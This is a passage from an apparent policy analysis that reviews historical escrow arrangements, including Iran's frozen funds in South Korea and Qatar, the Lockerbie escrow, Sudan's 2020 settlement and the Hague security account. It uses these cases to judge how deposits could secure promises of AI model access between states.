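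Also, $5 billion probably would not have changed Trump's mind, because he had campaigned against the JCPOA and the sum would have been small next to the US federal budget. The custodian might not have paid, either, because the United States had just shown that it could make banks in Asia, Europe and the Gulf hold back Iran's money without owning them or taking them to court. A receiving state that wanted a deposit from the United States would need a custodian that could survive losing access to dollars, or one that Washington was unwilling to punish.

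### Small steps and a change of president

The small matched steps let each side check what the other had done before taking the next one, and neither side gained much by cheating on a single payment. The installments continued for two years, while the United States abandoned the JCPOA, but that contrast alone may not show that small steps work better than large bargains.

The timing of the American withdrawal fits the change of president better than the change in the size of the steps. The JCPOA replaced the installments in January 2016, and the United States kept to it for the rest of Barack Obama's term. The United States left under Donald Trump, who took office a year later, though the agreement had not changed. By then the JCPOA had lasted almost 28 months, longer than the interim deal.

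This is not conclusive, because Obama's government carried out the larger deal for only one year and no new president had to decide whether to continue the installments. Trump also kept renewing the waivers for a year, so the change of president did not end the deal at once. But the installment system would not have stopped Trump from ending the payments, because a president could have done so by no longer writing to banks. The JCPOA's regular waivers similarly gave him a convenient date to leave.

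The installment arrangement may also have lasted because both governments wanted the larger bargain. When Torkan complained about the money Iran couldn't withdraw, he added, "What matters is to reach a final solution." Iran might have been less patient if $700 million a month had been all it could hope for. An AI access deal made entirely of small steps would lack that incentive unless the later steps were worth waiting for.

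Small steps limit what a receiving state loses when the other side backs out. If a payment had been missed during the interim deal, Iran would have lost at most $550 million and the nuclear work it had given up since the previous payment. By 2018, Iran had dismantled much of its programme and was relying on oil sales that Washington could disrupt within months. Free Malaysia Today's *Iran demands US$6 bil oil payment from South Korea* (2019) reported that about $6 billion for Iranian oil was stuck in two South Korean banks, nearly 11 times the largest installment. Iran summoned the South Korean ambassador to demand payment, but the money stayed in South Korea until 2023, when it moved to Qatar under new conditions.

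## Iranian money held in Qatar, 2023–2026

In September 2023, about $6 billion of Iranian money stuck in South Korea was moved to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange between Iran and the United States. Iran still owned the money but could spend it only on humanitarian goods, under American supervision. Less than four weeks later, the United States and Qatar cut off access before Iran had bought anything. In June 2026, the United States promised to make the money available as part of an agreement to end a war. In August, Iran's central bank said it was still waiting for the money.

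Qatar was a natural place to keep the money because it had carried messages between the United States and Iran. But its banks were never neutral custodians, because they could not safely pay anyone on Iran's behalf without American permission.

### The prisoner exchange

The two governments agreed on the outline of the exchange in August 2023. Each would free five prisoners, and Iran would get limited use of its oil money. Iran International's *Iran Keeps Details Of Tehran-Washington Deal Under Wraps* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry had confirmed there was a time frame for both the prisoner releases and the money but refused to disclose the terms. Critics in both countries were already attacking the deal.

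Secretary of State Antony Blinken signed a waiver that let banks in South Korea, Qatar and three European countries move the money. Banks in Europe converted it into euros, and it reached accounts in Qatar on September 18. The five Americans left Tehran for Doha the same day.

In the 1981 hostage exchange, Iran had received its share of the money outright. In 2023, the money only changed banks.

The permitted goods were food, medicine, medical devices and farm products. If Iran wanted to buy $10 million of insulin from a Danish manufacturer, a Qatari bank would pay the manufacturer directly under US Treasury oversight, and Iran would never handle the cash. Iran could already have bought such goods while the money was in South Korea, but Korean banks had been too cautious to process many purchases, so the main benefit of the move was supposed to be a custodian willing to make the payments.

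### Access stops after 24 days

On October 7, Hamas attacked Israel. Iran had armed and financed Hamas for years, although Blinken said the United States had not seen evidence that Iran directed this attack. On October 12, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo told members of Congress that the United States and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. Blinken said that Iran had not spent any of it and that the United States kept the right to freeze it. Iran's mission to the United Nations replied that the United States could not go back on its agreement with Iran.

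Nobody had found Iran in breach. The publicly known conditions concerned what Iran bought, and it had bought nothing. No tribunal or inspector took part in the decision. Washington did not have to cancel the waiver, because Qatar agreed to hold the money.

The American government's argument for blocking Iran's access to the money was that $6 billion for food and medicine could free $6 billion of Iran's other income for weapons. That was equally true in September 2023, when officials defended the deal by stressing the limits on spending. Hamas's attack on Israel in October changed the politics of the deal much more than the risk of misuse.

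Iran could not undo its side of the exchange because the prisoners had gone home. A receiving state would be in the same position if it dismantled a data centre in return for remote access to a model. The promising state could then cut off access during an unrelated crisis, for reasons that many people would find persuasive.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The money was still in Qatar when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports in April, according to a Reuters report by Shalal (2026), *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*. In late May, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led a delegation to Doha to discuss the frozen money.

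In mid-June, the two presidents digitally signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding. It had 14 points and left many of the hardest questions to a final deal, as ARY News' *US releases full text of US-Iran MOU* (2026) noted. The governments gave themselves 60 days to reach that deal and could extend this if both agreed.

Paragraph 11 of the US-Iran memorandum dealt with the frozen money. According to i24NEWS's *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official* (2026), which paraphrases an American official's reading of the memorandum to reporters, the United States would make all of Iran's frozen or restricted funds fully available, and the two sides would agree during the negotiations on how to release and use them. Iran's central bank could choose who ultimately received payments. The Iranian version, in China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full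 text of US-Iran MoU* (2026), also left the procedures to the negotiations, and added that Washington would issue the necessary licences.

The two published versions agreed on the main point, but the promise about the frozen money had no deadline of its own. The text in Gulf News' *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) was much more precise about other commitments. It required the United States to start removing the blockade immediately and finish within 30 days, and to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports as soon as the memorandum was signed. For the frozen money, the United States only had to negotiate a procedure, and either government could delay that by rejecting the other's proposals.

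A deposit could not have secured paragraph 11 as written, because the paragraph set no date by which the money was due. An AI access deal would have the same problem if it promised a model "under procedures to be agreed". The receiving state would need a default procedure that took effect on a fixed date if the talks failed.

ABC News' *Key takeaways from the 14-point memorandum of understanding between US, Iran* (2026) reported that the clause could cover about $100 billion, but that relief would not be immediate and would depend on Iran's future compliance. One senior American official called the memorandum a "gentleman's agreement" and questioned what such an agreement with Iran was worth.

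### Two accounts of the same money

Within a week, the governments gave different accounts of what would happen next. Iran announced that the United States had agreed to release $12 billion, but Washington did not confirm it, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026). On June 29, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, gave more detail, saying that $6 billion held in Qatar would be released, according to an Associated Press report in the Winnipeg Free Press, *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026). The best description of the American plan is in The Jerusalem Post's *US, Qatar work to release billions to Iran for humanitarian goods*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

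| Question | Iranian officials | American officials and people familiar with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| How much money? | $6 billion of the $12 billion that Pezeshkian said was in Qatar | $6 billion to begin with |
| How could Iran use it? | It would be "returned to the country" | Iran's central bank would buy food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, possibly American ones |
| What did access depend on? | Plans already made, with follow-up under way | Iran's compliance and its continued participation in talks |
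| Had any money moved by June 29? | Qatar was going to release it | No |

The accounts conflict more over what the two sides had agreed than over what had happened. Pezeshkian spoke of a future release, so both governments could be right that no money had moved. The important difference is whether the money would return to Iran or stay in Doha to pay approved suppliers. The reported American plan essentially repeated the 2023 arrangement and was narrower than a clause that let Iran's central bank choose the recipients, though Washington could answer that the same clause left the procedures open.

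The $12 billion figure comes only from Iran and is twice what moved to Qatar in 2023. The Associated Press interpreted Pezeshkian's remarks as an attempt to win Iranian public support for the interim deal. American officials had a reason to stress the conditions, because a large payment to Iran would be unpopular in the United States. The Jerusalem Post reported on June 20 that Iran had not accepted the humanitarian plan and wanted a first pool of $24 billion released immediately.

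Iran and the United States had trouble agreeing on whether they were meeting. On June 30, Iran said it was sending a technical delegation to Doha to follow up on the money. Two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, were already there, but Qatar's foreign ministry said they had come to see the mediators and not to negotiate directly with Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to hold talks for release of frozen funds in Qatar*.

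The Iranian delegation met Qatari and Pakistani mediators to discuss releasing part of the $6 billion. *Iran-Qatar Talks Focus on $6B Frozen Assets, US MoU Breaches* (2026), which draws on Iran's official news agency, reported that Iran also accused the United States of violating the memorandum. Iran's negotiator Kazem Gharibabadi said the commitments formed "an integrated package", so neither side could choose which ones to keep. A new group would monitor how the two governments carried out the memorandum, which is a weaker role than the tribunal in The Hague had.

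### After the fighting resumed

The ceasefire broke down on July 8. Later that month, President Trump announced a plan to use frozen Iranian assets to compensate the owners of commercial ships that Iran had hit in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called this "an incendiary precedent" and warned that no country's assets would be safe if governments made confiscation normal, as Hilotin (2026) reported in *'No one's assets are safe'*. By then, American forces had struck Iran on 13 consecutive nights.

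Five weeks earlier, Trump had told reporters, "it isn't our money, it is their money, and we froze it". But in early June, before the memorandum, a source had told CBS News that the Treasury would use Iranian assets to help Gulf allies recover from Iranian attacks, according to *Treasury Department plans to use Iranian assets to help U.S. Gulf allies*.

It is unclear whether Trump's plan included the money in Qatar. Hilotin's *Frozen Iranian assets to pay for damages to ships* reports that at the end of July he spoke of frozen funds under American control. The United States could stop Qatari banks from paying Iran's suppliers by threatening the banks with sanctions. To give the money to shipowners, the United States would probably need Qatar to hand it over. That would be a much bigger step for Qatar than blocking payments, because it could describe a block as temporary but would have to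 explain to Iran why the money was gone.

On August 19, just after the 60 days for reaching a final deal ran out, Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, said the United States had not released any frozen money under the memorandum. *Глава ЦБ Ирана заявил о неразблокировке средств США по соглашению* (Rumyantseva, 2026), a Russian news report, cites Iran's Mehr agency for the statement. Hemmati had an interest in blaming Washington, but his statement matches what American officials had said in June.

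Later in August, the Treasury increased American pressure with a sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. On December 2, it said the campaign had cut Iran off from the networks it used to move money, and an official told reporters that "any lifeline that Iran has is going to be targeted" (Shalal). The naval blockade was still in force on December 6, according to *Iran admits the U.S. blockade is 'more hostile, more vicious and more ugly'* (Ma, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a release of the money in Qatar by then, and Washington is unlikely to have allowed one during such a campaign.

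### A custodian that depends on one party

The United States kept control of Iran's money after it was moved from banks in South Korea to banks in Qatar. Qatar's international banks, like South Korea's, need access to dollars. Qatar also ties its currency to the dollar and hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East. Its government could talk to both Iran and the United States, but it had far more to lose by defying the United States.

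Qatar may have stopped payments in October 2023 mainly for reasons other than fear of sanctions. It had accepted American oversight from the start and may have thought the request reasonable. It was also trying to negotiate the release of hostages in Gaza, for which it needed good relations with Washington. But a custodian's reason for stopping payments makes no difference to the party waiting for the money.

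The security account in the Netherlands did better because Iran, whose money was at stake, had little power over the Dutch central bank. It doesn't show whether a custodian would defy the United States, because the payments went to American claimants and Washington wanted them made.

A deposit from the United States would create that test. Suppose Washington puts $1 billion in a Qatari bank as security for giving another country access to a model by January 1. The model arrives late, and the decider orders the bank to pay. Washington says the ruling is wrong and threatens the bank with sanctions. Even if the bank earns $5 million a year for holding the deposit, it would risk its whole international business by paying. If Washington expected the bank to give in nine times out of ten, its expected loss from missing the deadline would be only $100 million.

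But Iran is an extreme case. It was already under US sanctions, and few American politicians would defend paying it. The United States would find it harder to threaten a bank for paying Japan or India under an agreement the United States had itself signed. Such a threat would also make other states less willing to accept US deposits. These deterrents might protect a friendly receiving state, but a rival such as China could rely on them much less.

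The same Qatari bank might be safer if China had promised the United States access to a model, because China has less power to cut a bank off from dollars. But China would then worry that Washington could press the bank to hand over the deposit even if the model had arrived on time.

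## Libyan and Sudanese compensation held until the United States acted

In 2003, Libya put $2.7 billion into a Swiss escrow account for the families of people killed in the Lockerbie bombing. The families would receive all of it only if the United States lifted its sanctions by a set date. Otherwise, Libya could take back much of the money. In 2020, Sudan put $335 million into escrow on similar terms for victims of terrorist attacks. By contrast, the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in 2026 set no date for releasing Iran's money.

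The Libyan and Sudanese accounts came closest to putting a deadline on the stronger party, the United States. The US government had no money in either, but American victims could collect only if it acted, so they had a reason to press it.

### Tying the Lockerbie money to sanctions

On December 21, 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, 189 of them American. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya starting in 1992, and the United States and Britain demanded compensation. After Congress changed the law to let victims of terrorism sue foreign states, the victims' families sued Libya and their lawyers began negotiating a settlement.

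The two governments left the lawyers to it. According to Schwartz (2007), in *Dealing with a “Rogue State”*, they were surprised to learn in October 2002 that the lawyers had tied the compensation to American policy. Schwartz was a State Department lawyer who took part in the government's own talks with Libya. The settlement offered each family up to $10 million in three payments:

| Condition | Payment per family | Date of the decision |
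|---|---|---|
| End of UN sanctions | $4 million | September 12, 2003 |
| End of specified US economic sanctions | $4 million | September 20, 2004 |
| Removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million | June 30, 2006 |

Representatives of 269 of the 270 victims accepted. The custodian was the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks.

The settlement was under court seal, so its terms are known mainly from press reports and the parties' statements. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Washington had eight months to lift its sanctions. If it took longer, each family would receive $5 million in total and Libya could reclaim the other $1.35 billion. The eight months ran from the end of UN sanctions, so the deadline was May 12, 2004.

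Libya and the families apparently had opposite ideas about whom the deadline would hurry. Schwartz thinks Libya expected the families to want the sanctions lifted and the US government to want the families paid. The families seem to have expected Libya to hurry to meet Washington's demands, because once the money was gone, the families would gain nothing from an end to sanctions and might become powerful opponents of it.

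The US government did not consider itself bound by the deadline. In July 2002, a senior State Department official had told the families' lawyers that the terms of their settlement would not affect decisions on sanctions. The government had not signed the settlement, so it could miss the deadline without breaking a promise.

### Three extensions and a withdrawal

In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Its prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, then urged the United States to lift its sanctions by May 12, according to OODA Loop's (2004) summary of a New York Times interview. The United States eased some restrictions in February and April but kept others.

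Libya extended the deadline to July 22 and then to September 22 (Blanchard 2005, *Libya*, Congressional Research Service). On September 20, two days before the final deadline, President George W. Bush ended most economic sanctions and released about $1 billion of frozen Libyan assets. The families received their second $4 million.

The remaining condition was Libya's removal from the terrorism list. The families' lawyers and US negotiators secured a third extension, to April 30, 2005, but Washington still had doubts about Libya. The most serious concerned an alleged Libyan plot in 2003 to assassinate Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia.

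Libya then took back the final installment. Fox News' *Libya Withdraws Lockerbie Victims' Money* cites a Libyan central bank official who said the government had withdrawn half a billion dollars from the account. Blanchard cites an April 9 Associated Press report of the withdrawal, published three weeks before the extended deadline. ABC's Good Morning America dated the withdrawal to February. On either date, Libya seems to have taken the money early, unless the sealed agreement contained some other date. The Second Circuit, a US appeals court, later gave a simpler account in *Emery Celli Brinckerhoff & Abady LLP v. Plaintiff Committee* (2009), saying that Libya withheld the payment because Washington missed the deadline.

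Abdullah, by then king, pardoned the accused Libyans in August 2005. The United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on June 30, 2006, 14 months after the last escrow deadline. Shortly before, Libya had said it no longer had to pay the final $2 million per family. VOA reported that members of Congress threatened to block funding for full diplomatic relations. The State Department called the payment a matter for Libya and the families' lawyers, although it was urging Libya to extend the escrow arrangement.

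The delay cost the US government nothing directly, but 269 families lost $2 million each, or $538 million in total. Libya got that money back and was removed from the list anyway. Paying a forfeited deposit to the receiving state creates a similar problem, because that state may then gain from lateness. Libya had been asking to be removed, and there is no sign that it tried to delay this, but once it had the money back, it had a reason to keep it.

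### How the 2008 settlement closed the gap

With no money left in escrow, the families needed another way to make Libya pay. Congress had started to help them before Libya came off the list. The 2006 edition of Blanchard's *Libya* describes a nonbinding Senate resolution of June 7 that urged the president not to accept a Libyan representative's credentials without an understanding that Libya would keep working in good faith to settle victims' claims. Congress later gave Libya a stronger reason to settle by making it easier for victims of terrorism to seize foreign states' property. In July 2008, it passed a law that would exempt Libya from those rules once the administration certified that it had received enough money for American victims.

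The United States and Libya signed a settlement on August 14, 2008. By then, Libya had paid 268 families $8 million each and was still withholding the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington settles American suits against Libya*. The settlement created a $1.8 billion fund. CBS News reported that $1.5 billion was for American claims over Lockerbie and the 1986 Berlin nightclub bombing, and $300 million for Libyan victims of the air strikes the United States launched in response to the nightclub attack.

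This time, the US government controlled the order of events. A State Department briefing in Scoop's *U.S-Libya Claims Settlement Agreement* explains that the government certified the payment to Congress, and the president ended the lawsuits, only after the $1.5 billion had reached an account at the Federal Reserve. The Second Circuit confirms that the families received their last $2 million. They had waited more than two years after Libya came off the list.

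The families were eventually paid because Congress and the administration pressured Libya. The original deadline was meant to work partly by pressuring Washington, but by 2008 it no longer had any force.

Some victims were worse off under the settlement. Mihai Alimanestianu died in the 1989 bombing of a French airliner, UTA Flight 772. His family won a judgment against Libya in an American court, but the settlement canceled it. The family argued that the US government had taken their property and owed them compensation, but they lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Off the Hook for Vacated Terror Judgment against Libya*.

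### Sudan's $335 million

Victims of al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania sued Sudan, accusing it of supporting al-Qaeda, which Sudan denied. American courts awarded them about $10.2 billion, but *The United States Settles Claims Against Sudan* (Bettauer, 2023) notes that Sudan had no blocked assets left in the United States for them to seize. The $335 million that Sudan put into escrow was about 3 percent of the court awards, and it also had to cover claims from the 2000 attack on the warship USS Cole and the 2008 killing of John Granville, an American aid official.

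Sudan's army had overthrown its long-time ruler, Omar al-Bashir, in April 2019. The new government urgently wanted to leave the terrorism list, because its economy was collapsing and the listing was an obstacle to debt relief. It also wanted to regain sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state from lawsuits in another country's courts. The president could remove Sudan from the list unless Congress objected within 45 days, but restoring immunity required a new law.

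| Date | Step | Days after the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2020 | Sudan pays $335 million into escrow | 0 |
| October 30, 2020 | The two governments sign a claims agreement | 8 |
| December 8, 2020 | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo rescinds Sudan's listing | 47 |
| December 27, 2020 | The Sudan Claims Resolution Act becomes law | 66 |
| February 9, 2021 | The claims agreement enters into force | 110 |
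| March 11, 2021 | The United States receives the money from escrow | 140 |
| March 20, 2021 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken certifies receipt, which restores immunity | 149 |

The White House announced the deposit the day after Sudan made it, and a State Department spokesperson gave the release date in Middle East Eye's *US receives $335m from Sudan as compensation for militant attacks*. Bettauer gives the dates of the other steps.

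The parties to the escrow agreement were Sudan's central bank, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and an escrow agent. They did not publish it, but a statement on the Sudan Embassy's *U.S.-Sudan Signing Ceremony on Bilateral Claims Agreement* (2020) page names two conditions for releasing the money: removing Sudan from the list and passing the immunity law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sudan's Removal from the State Sponsors of Terrorism List* (2020), Sudan could reclaim the money if Congress did not pass the law within a year of the deposit.

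Congress acted about ten months before the one-year deadline. If it had missed the deadline, Sudan could have taken back the $335 million in October 2021, three days before its army seized power again. The victims would then have had to negotiate with a military government.

Sudan still had to trust Washington briefly at the end, because its immunity returned only when Blinken certified that the money had arrived, not when Congress passed the law. For nine days, Sudan had neither the money nor the immunity. That risk was small compared with the one Iran took when it dismantled much of its nuclear programme.

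### What the victims did to Sudan's deal

American victims disagreed about legislation to restore Sudan's immunity. The families of the embassy victims needed Congress to pass it so that they could collect from the escrow. Families of people killed on September 11, 2001 were also suing Sudan. The Congressional Research Service thought such cases could still go ahead under another law if Sudan regained its immunity, but some September 11 victims raised concerns that complicated the discussions.

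Congress satisfied both groups by restoring immunity for everything except the September 11 litigation. Sudan therefore paid the entire $335 million without getting full immunity. Axios' *Trump grants immunity over 1998 U.S. Embassy bombings in Sudan deal* (2020) reported that the United States would make up for this with $700 million in aid and more than $200 million in loans.

Senators Bob Menendez and Chuck Schumer also objected that the administration's deal gave victims who became US citizens after the bombings about 90 percent less than those who were citizens by birth. Congress added $150 million of US public money to remove the difference. GAO's *Sudan Claims Resolution Act* (2022) found that 78 people qualified and that the injured among them received as much as people with similar injuries who were citizens when the bombings happened.

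Domestic pressure helped get a law passed, but it also changed what the foreign government got in return. If an AI access deal needed a legislative vote, lawmakers might likewise approve access on time but attach conditions that the receiving state had never accepted.

### How far the pressure explains the results

In Sudan's case, the victims clearly mattered to Washington. The White House presented the payment as a victory for them when it announced that Sudan would leave the list, and Pompeo (2020), in *Enactment of Legal Peace Legislation to Restore Sudan's Sovereign Immunities*, called their compensation a top priority. But Washington had other reasons to move quickly. A presidential election was eleven days away when Sudan announced on October 23 that it would normalize relations with Israel, a major goal of the Trump administration. The law firm Akin Gump names that decision and the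 $335 million payment as the two steps that led to Sudan's removal.

The one-year deadline probably had little to do with how quickly Congress acted. The immunity law was part of a huge spending bill that Congress had to pass around the end of the year, and leaving the law out might have delayed it for months.

Libya is a better test, because the same families waited for three decisions. When the Security Council voted to end UN sanctions, the United States abstained, and its representative said this was partly "to allow the families' settlement to go forward". This is the clearest evidence that the compensation influenced American policy, although the United States gave up little by abstaining because it kept its own sanctions.

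Libya's disarmament explains the end of the sanctions better than the deadline does. By September 2004, Libya had largely finished eliminating its weapons programmes, which was Washington's main demand. The second decision came two days before the deadline, so the deadline may have affected only the date. Even that is uncertain, because Libya had already extended the deadline twice and might have done so again.

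The third decision is the strongest evidence against the idea that domestic pressure can enforce a deadline. The United States let the deadline pass because it still had concerns about Libya's links to terrorism, even though the families stood to lose $538 million. It then removed Libya from the list when no money was left in escrow, over the objections of some of the same families. Bush hoped Libya would serve as a model for Iran and North Korea, and Libya's help against al-Qaeda was useful. American oil companies also wanted to work in Libya, but they had begun to return before it left the list, so oil alone cannot explain the removal.

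The families did not always press for speed, either. Early in 2004, Fox News reported that Glenn Johnson, who chaired a group representing about 150 of them, said Libya had to dismantle its weapons before the sanctions were lifted. The group's members had an interest in the money, but they had also lost relatives to a Libyan bomb.

France delayed the Lockerbie families' first payment while it bargained for its own citizens. It had settled its claims over UTA Flight 772 for far less than Libya offered the Lockerbie families, and Schwartz thinks the French government could not defend the difference at home. France threatened to veto the lifting of UN sanctions until Libya agreed to pay more.

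Foreign victims had much less influence in Washington. The State Department awarded some Americans hurt in the embassy bombings $10 million each for injuries such as severe burns, while the agreement with Sudan offered injured foreigners $400,000. GAO confirmed in December 2022 that the Americans who qualified under the new law had received their money. Bettauer could find no public information on whether the commission meant to pay the foreigners had been set up, though some of them may have settled with Sudan privately. Most people harmed by late access to AI would also live outside the country whose government caused the delay, so they could expect little help from its voters unless the deposit was payable to people in that country.

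## Which design features made the accounts pay

The United States had to approve payments from both Sudan's escrow and the Iranian account in Qatar. Sudan's escrow paid out in full within five months, but apparently none of the Iranian money had been spent after three years. The table compares the design of each account and lists the Bank of England escrow that ended the hostage crisis separately from the security account, because the two worked differently.

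| | Hostage escrow, 1981 | Security account, 1981 onward | Oil-for-Food, 1996–2003 | Installments to Iran, 2014–15 | Qatar, 2023 onward | Lockerbie, 2003–05 | Sudan, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money | Iran's | Iran's | Iraq's | Iran's | Iran's | Libya's | Sudan's |
| How it got there | US transferred frozen assets | US banks handed over frozen deposits | Oil buyers paid it in | Oil buyers paid local banks | South Korean banks sent it | Libya paid it in | Sudan paid it in |
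| Custodian | Bank of England | Bank run by the Dutch central bank | BNP, New York | Banks in the buyers' countries | Qatari banks | Bank for International Settlements | An escrow agent |
| Trigger | Hostages leave Iran | Tribunal award | Approved goods arrive; compensation share automatic | Set dates, plus nuclear steps | Purchase of humanitarian goods | End of sanctions; removal from terrorism list | Removal from terrorism list; immunity law |
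| Decider | Algeria | Nine-member tribunal | UN officials and sanctions committee | US, using IAEA reports | US and Qatar | Security Council, then US | US president and Congress |
| Top-up rule | None | Back to $500 million | None, but each sale added money | None | None | None | None |
| Who could block payment | Iran, by keeping the hostages | Neither government alone | Any committee member, on contracts it reviewed | US | US or Qatar | Veto holders on the Council, then US | US |
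| Outcome | Paid once the hostages left | Paid every private award; top-ups stopped in 1992 | Bought mostly approved goods; Iraq diverted about $1.8 billion | First $4.2 billion arrived; Iran struggled to spend it | No known payment by December 2026 | Paid $8 million of $10 million per family | Paid all $335 million |

All the money in the accounts belonged to the weaker side. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Sudan were under sanctions, and the stronger side usually held their money or could stop them from using it. The United States put up no security of its own. The $15 million it paid into the security account in 1996 was part of a settlement with Iran and became Iran's money. In Case A28, Iran objected to the one-sided arrangement, telling the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that nobody had ever required such a guarantee from a state in international litigation. A deposit for AI access would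 probably reverse the roles, because the state making the promise would usually be the stronger one.

### Putting money out of its owner's reach

The security account is the best evidence for taking money out of its owner's control in advance, because Iran could not stop the custodian from paying an award. Libya also gave up control of its money, but only until the escrow deadline, after which the families had nothing left to collect.

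In Qatar, the same feature, taking money away from its owner, worked against the party waiting for payment, because that party was Iran, which owned the money and wanted to spend it. The feature protects people the owner might owe, but it doesn't help an owner who is waiting to get the money back.

Owners had trouble recovering money even when it was no longer needed to cover claims. In 1981 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York received Iranian money for repaying bank loans. The account still held about $514 million in March 1987, according to a ruling by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1987). The claims registered against it came to $57 million, which the United States raised to $63 million to allow for a difference in interest rates. Even by the American figure, more than $450 million was surplus. The tribunal had told the two governments in 1986 to negotiate how much should go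 back to Iran. They failed to agree, and in May 1987 it ordered the United States to have most of the money transferred.

A forfeitable deposit must be returned to the state that made it if that state meets its obligations. A state has less reason to deliver on time if it expects to wait years for its money whether or not it does.

### Whether the custodian could resist pressure

The Dutch custodian and the UN account both had legal protection. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 986 (1995)* gave the Oil-for-Food account the privileges and immunities of the United Nations and barred anyone from seizing Iraq's oil before Iraq sold it. Iraq's creditors therefore could not intercept the money. But these immunities did not protect against the Security Council itself, which had created the account and later cut the share set aside for compensation.

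Other accounts paid without a custodian strong enough to resist pressure, because both governments wanted the money paid. The banks that sent Iran its installments in 2014 feared the US government and paid because it told them they could. In Sudan's case, the US central bank was itself a party to the escrow agreement.

An independent custodian did not guarantee payment in the Lockerbie case, either. The Bank for International Settlements could not pay the last installment because the United States had not taken Libya off the terrorism list. No custodian in the table paid against American wishes, so the accounts provide no evidence that one would.

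### Triggers and fresh consent

The most dependable payments in the sample were automatic. Once the hostages had left Iran or the tribunal had issued an award, neither government had to agree again before the money moved. The compensation share of Iraq's oil income was also paid automatically.

Several accounts paid out even though they needed repeated approval. Each installment to Iran in 2014 required American letters to the banks, and OFAC warned that Washington could revoke the relief at any time if Iran broke its commitments. All eight payments in the first schedule still arrived. Oil-for-Food also needed regular renewal, because Resolution 986 initially ran for only 180 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* lists thirteen phases, so the Security Council kept renewing the programme for more than six years.

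Requiring fresh consent did allow delays. By May 2002, the United States had placed almost $5 billion of goods for Iraq on hold, although it said that 90 percent of contracts went through. When war began in March 2003, the escrow account still held more than $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service attributes this balance to oil income growing faster than Iraq signed import contracts, so the holds do not fully explain it. About $9 billion went to a development fund for Iraq after the government that had sold the oil fell.

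### A decider the parties cannot replace

The record of the tribunal in The Hague supports using an independent decider. The tribunal ruled against Iran over the security account and against the United States over the surplus in New York, and neither government could dismiss it for an unwelcome ruling.

In the Lockerbie escrow, too, the parties could not replace the decider. Libya and the families had signed the settlement, but the last two payments depended on the US government, which had its own reasons for keeping Libya on the terrorism list and had never accepted the deadline. A decider therefore has to have no stake in the outcome, as well as being hard to remove.

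The body deciding claims did not always have to be impartial. After the 2008 settlement with Libya, an American commission decided individual claims on the $1.5 billion fund. Libya had little reason to object, since it had already paid and would owe no more if the commission was generous. Even with the money in hand, the commission did not finish its two Libya programmes until 2013, five years after the settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

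### Small steps

Small matched steps worked well in the 2014 installments. The Lockerbie settlement also paid in steps, but the last one failed. The families had already received 80 percent of the money, so the steps limited their loss without securing the rest.

It may matter that the failed step came last. A government that missed one of Iran's early installments would have put the later ones and the permanent nuclear deal at risk. The Lockerbie settlement offered nothing after the third payment, so missing it put no further deal at risk. Dividing a promise into steps does not remove this problem, because one step is always last.

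Short steps also discouraged longer transactions. The sanctions relief in 2014 covered only business that companies began and completed within its six-month term. OFAC gave the example of a contract signed on January 25 for car kits to be delivered on July 25. Delivery would come five days after the relief ended, so the seller could face sanctions. The governments later extended the relief, but a company signing in January could not count on that.

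### The duty to replenish

Only the security account came with a duty to replenish it, and Iran honoured that duty for about a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *No Rush for Iran's Oil After Import Ban Lifted* (1990) reported that Iran had paid the American oil company Amoco $600 million in June for its share of an oil field Iran had expropriated. The payment tested the duty especially hard because it took the balance well below $500 million.

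Iran was short of foreign currency and offered to pay in oil, but Washington refused. In November, the United States instead relaxed its ban on Iranian oil so that American companies could buy some, provided they paid into the account. Oil-for-Food later used the same method of collecting money directly from the buyer. But no company had bought any Iranian oil by late December, because the world had a glut of the heavy crude that Iran mainly sold.

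Iran must have filled the gap some other way, since the tribunal dated its breach from November 1992. Its refusal to top up the account from then on is the evidence against relying on a duty to do so, because Iran had already shown that it could top up the account during a currency shortage.

### People at home who lose from delay

American victims helped push Congress to act on Sudan. American claimants may also have influenced the United States in 1990, when it loosened its trade ban on Iran to keep money in an account that paid American companies. But the United States also wanted Iran to respect the boycott of Iraq, which had just invaded Kuwait, and wanted more sources of oil in case of war.

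This pressure can achieve little, as the Lockerbie families found. They had still not received the last payment when the United States renewed diplomatic ties with Libya in 2006. Glenn Johnson, the chairman of the families' group, told Good Morning America that the State Department had "dropped the ball".

It also matters whether the people owed money live where they can influence the government that has to pay. American claimants could lobby Washington, but after 1992 the missing money had to come from Tehran, where they had no influence.

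### Captured money and the need to act again

Payment was generally reliable when it came from money its owner could no longer withdraw, and unreliable when a state had to act again. The best evidence comes from the security account, where the same tribunal ruled on both awards and Iran's duty to top up the account. The custodian paid the awards, but the tribunal had no way to make Iran pay when it asked for a new deposit in 2004. The parties, tribunal and account were the same in both cases, so the difference was probably whether the custodian or Iran had to move the money.

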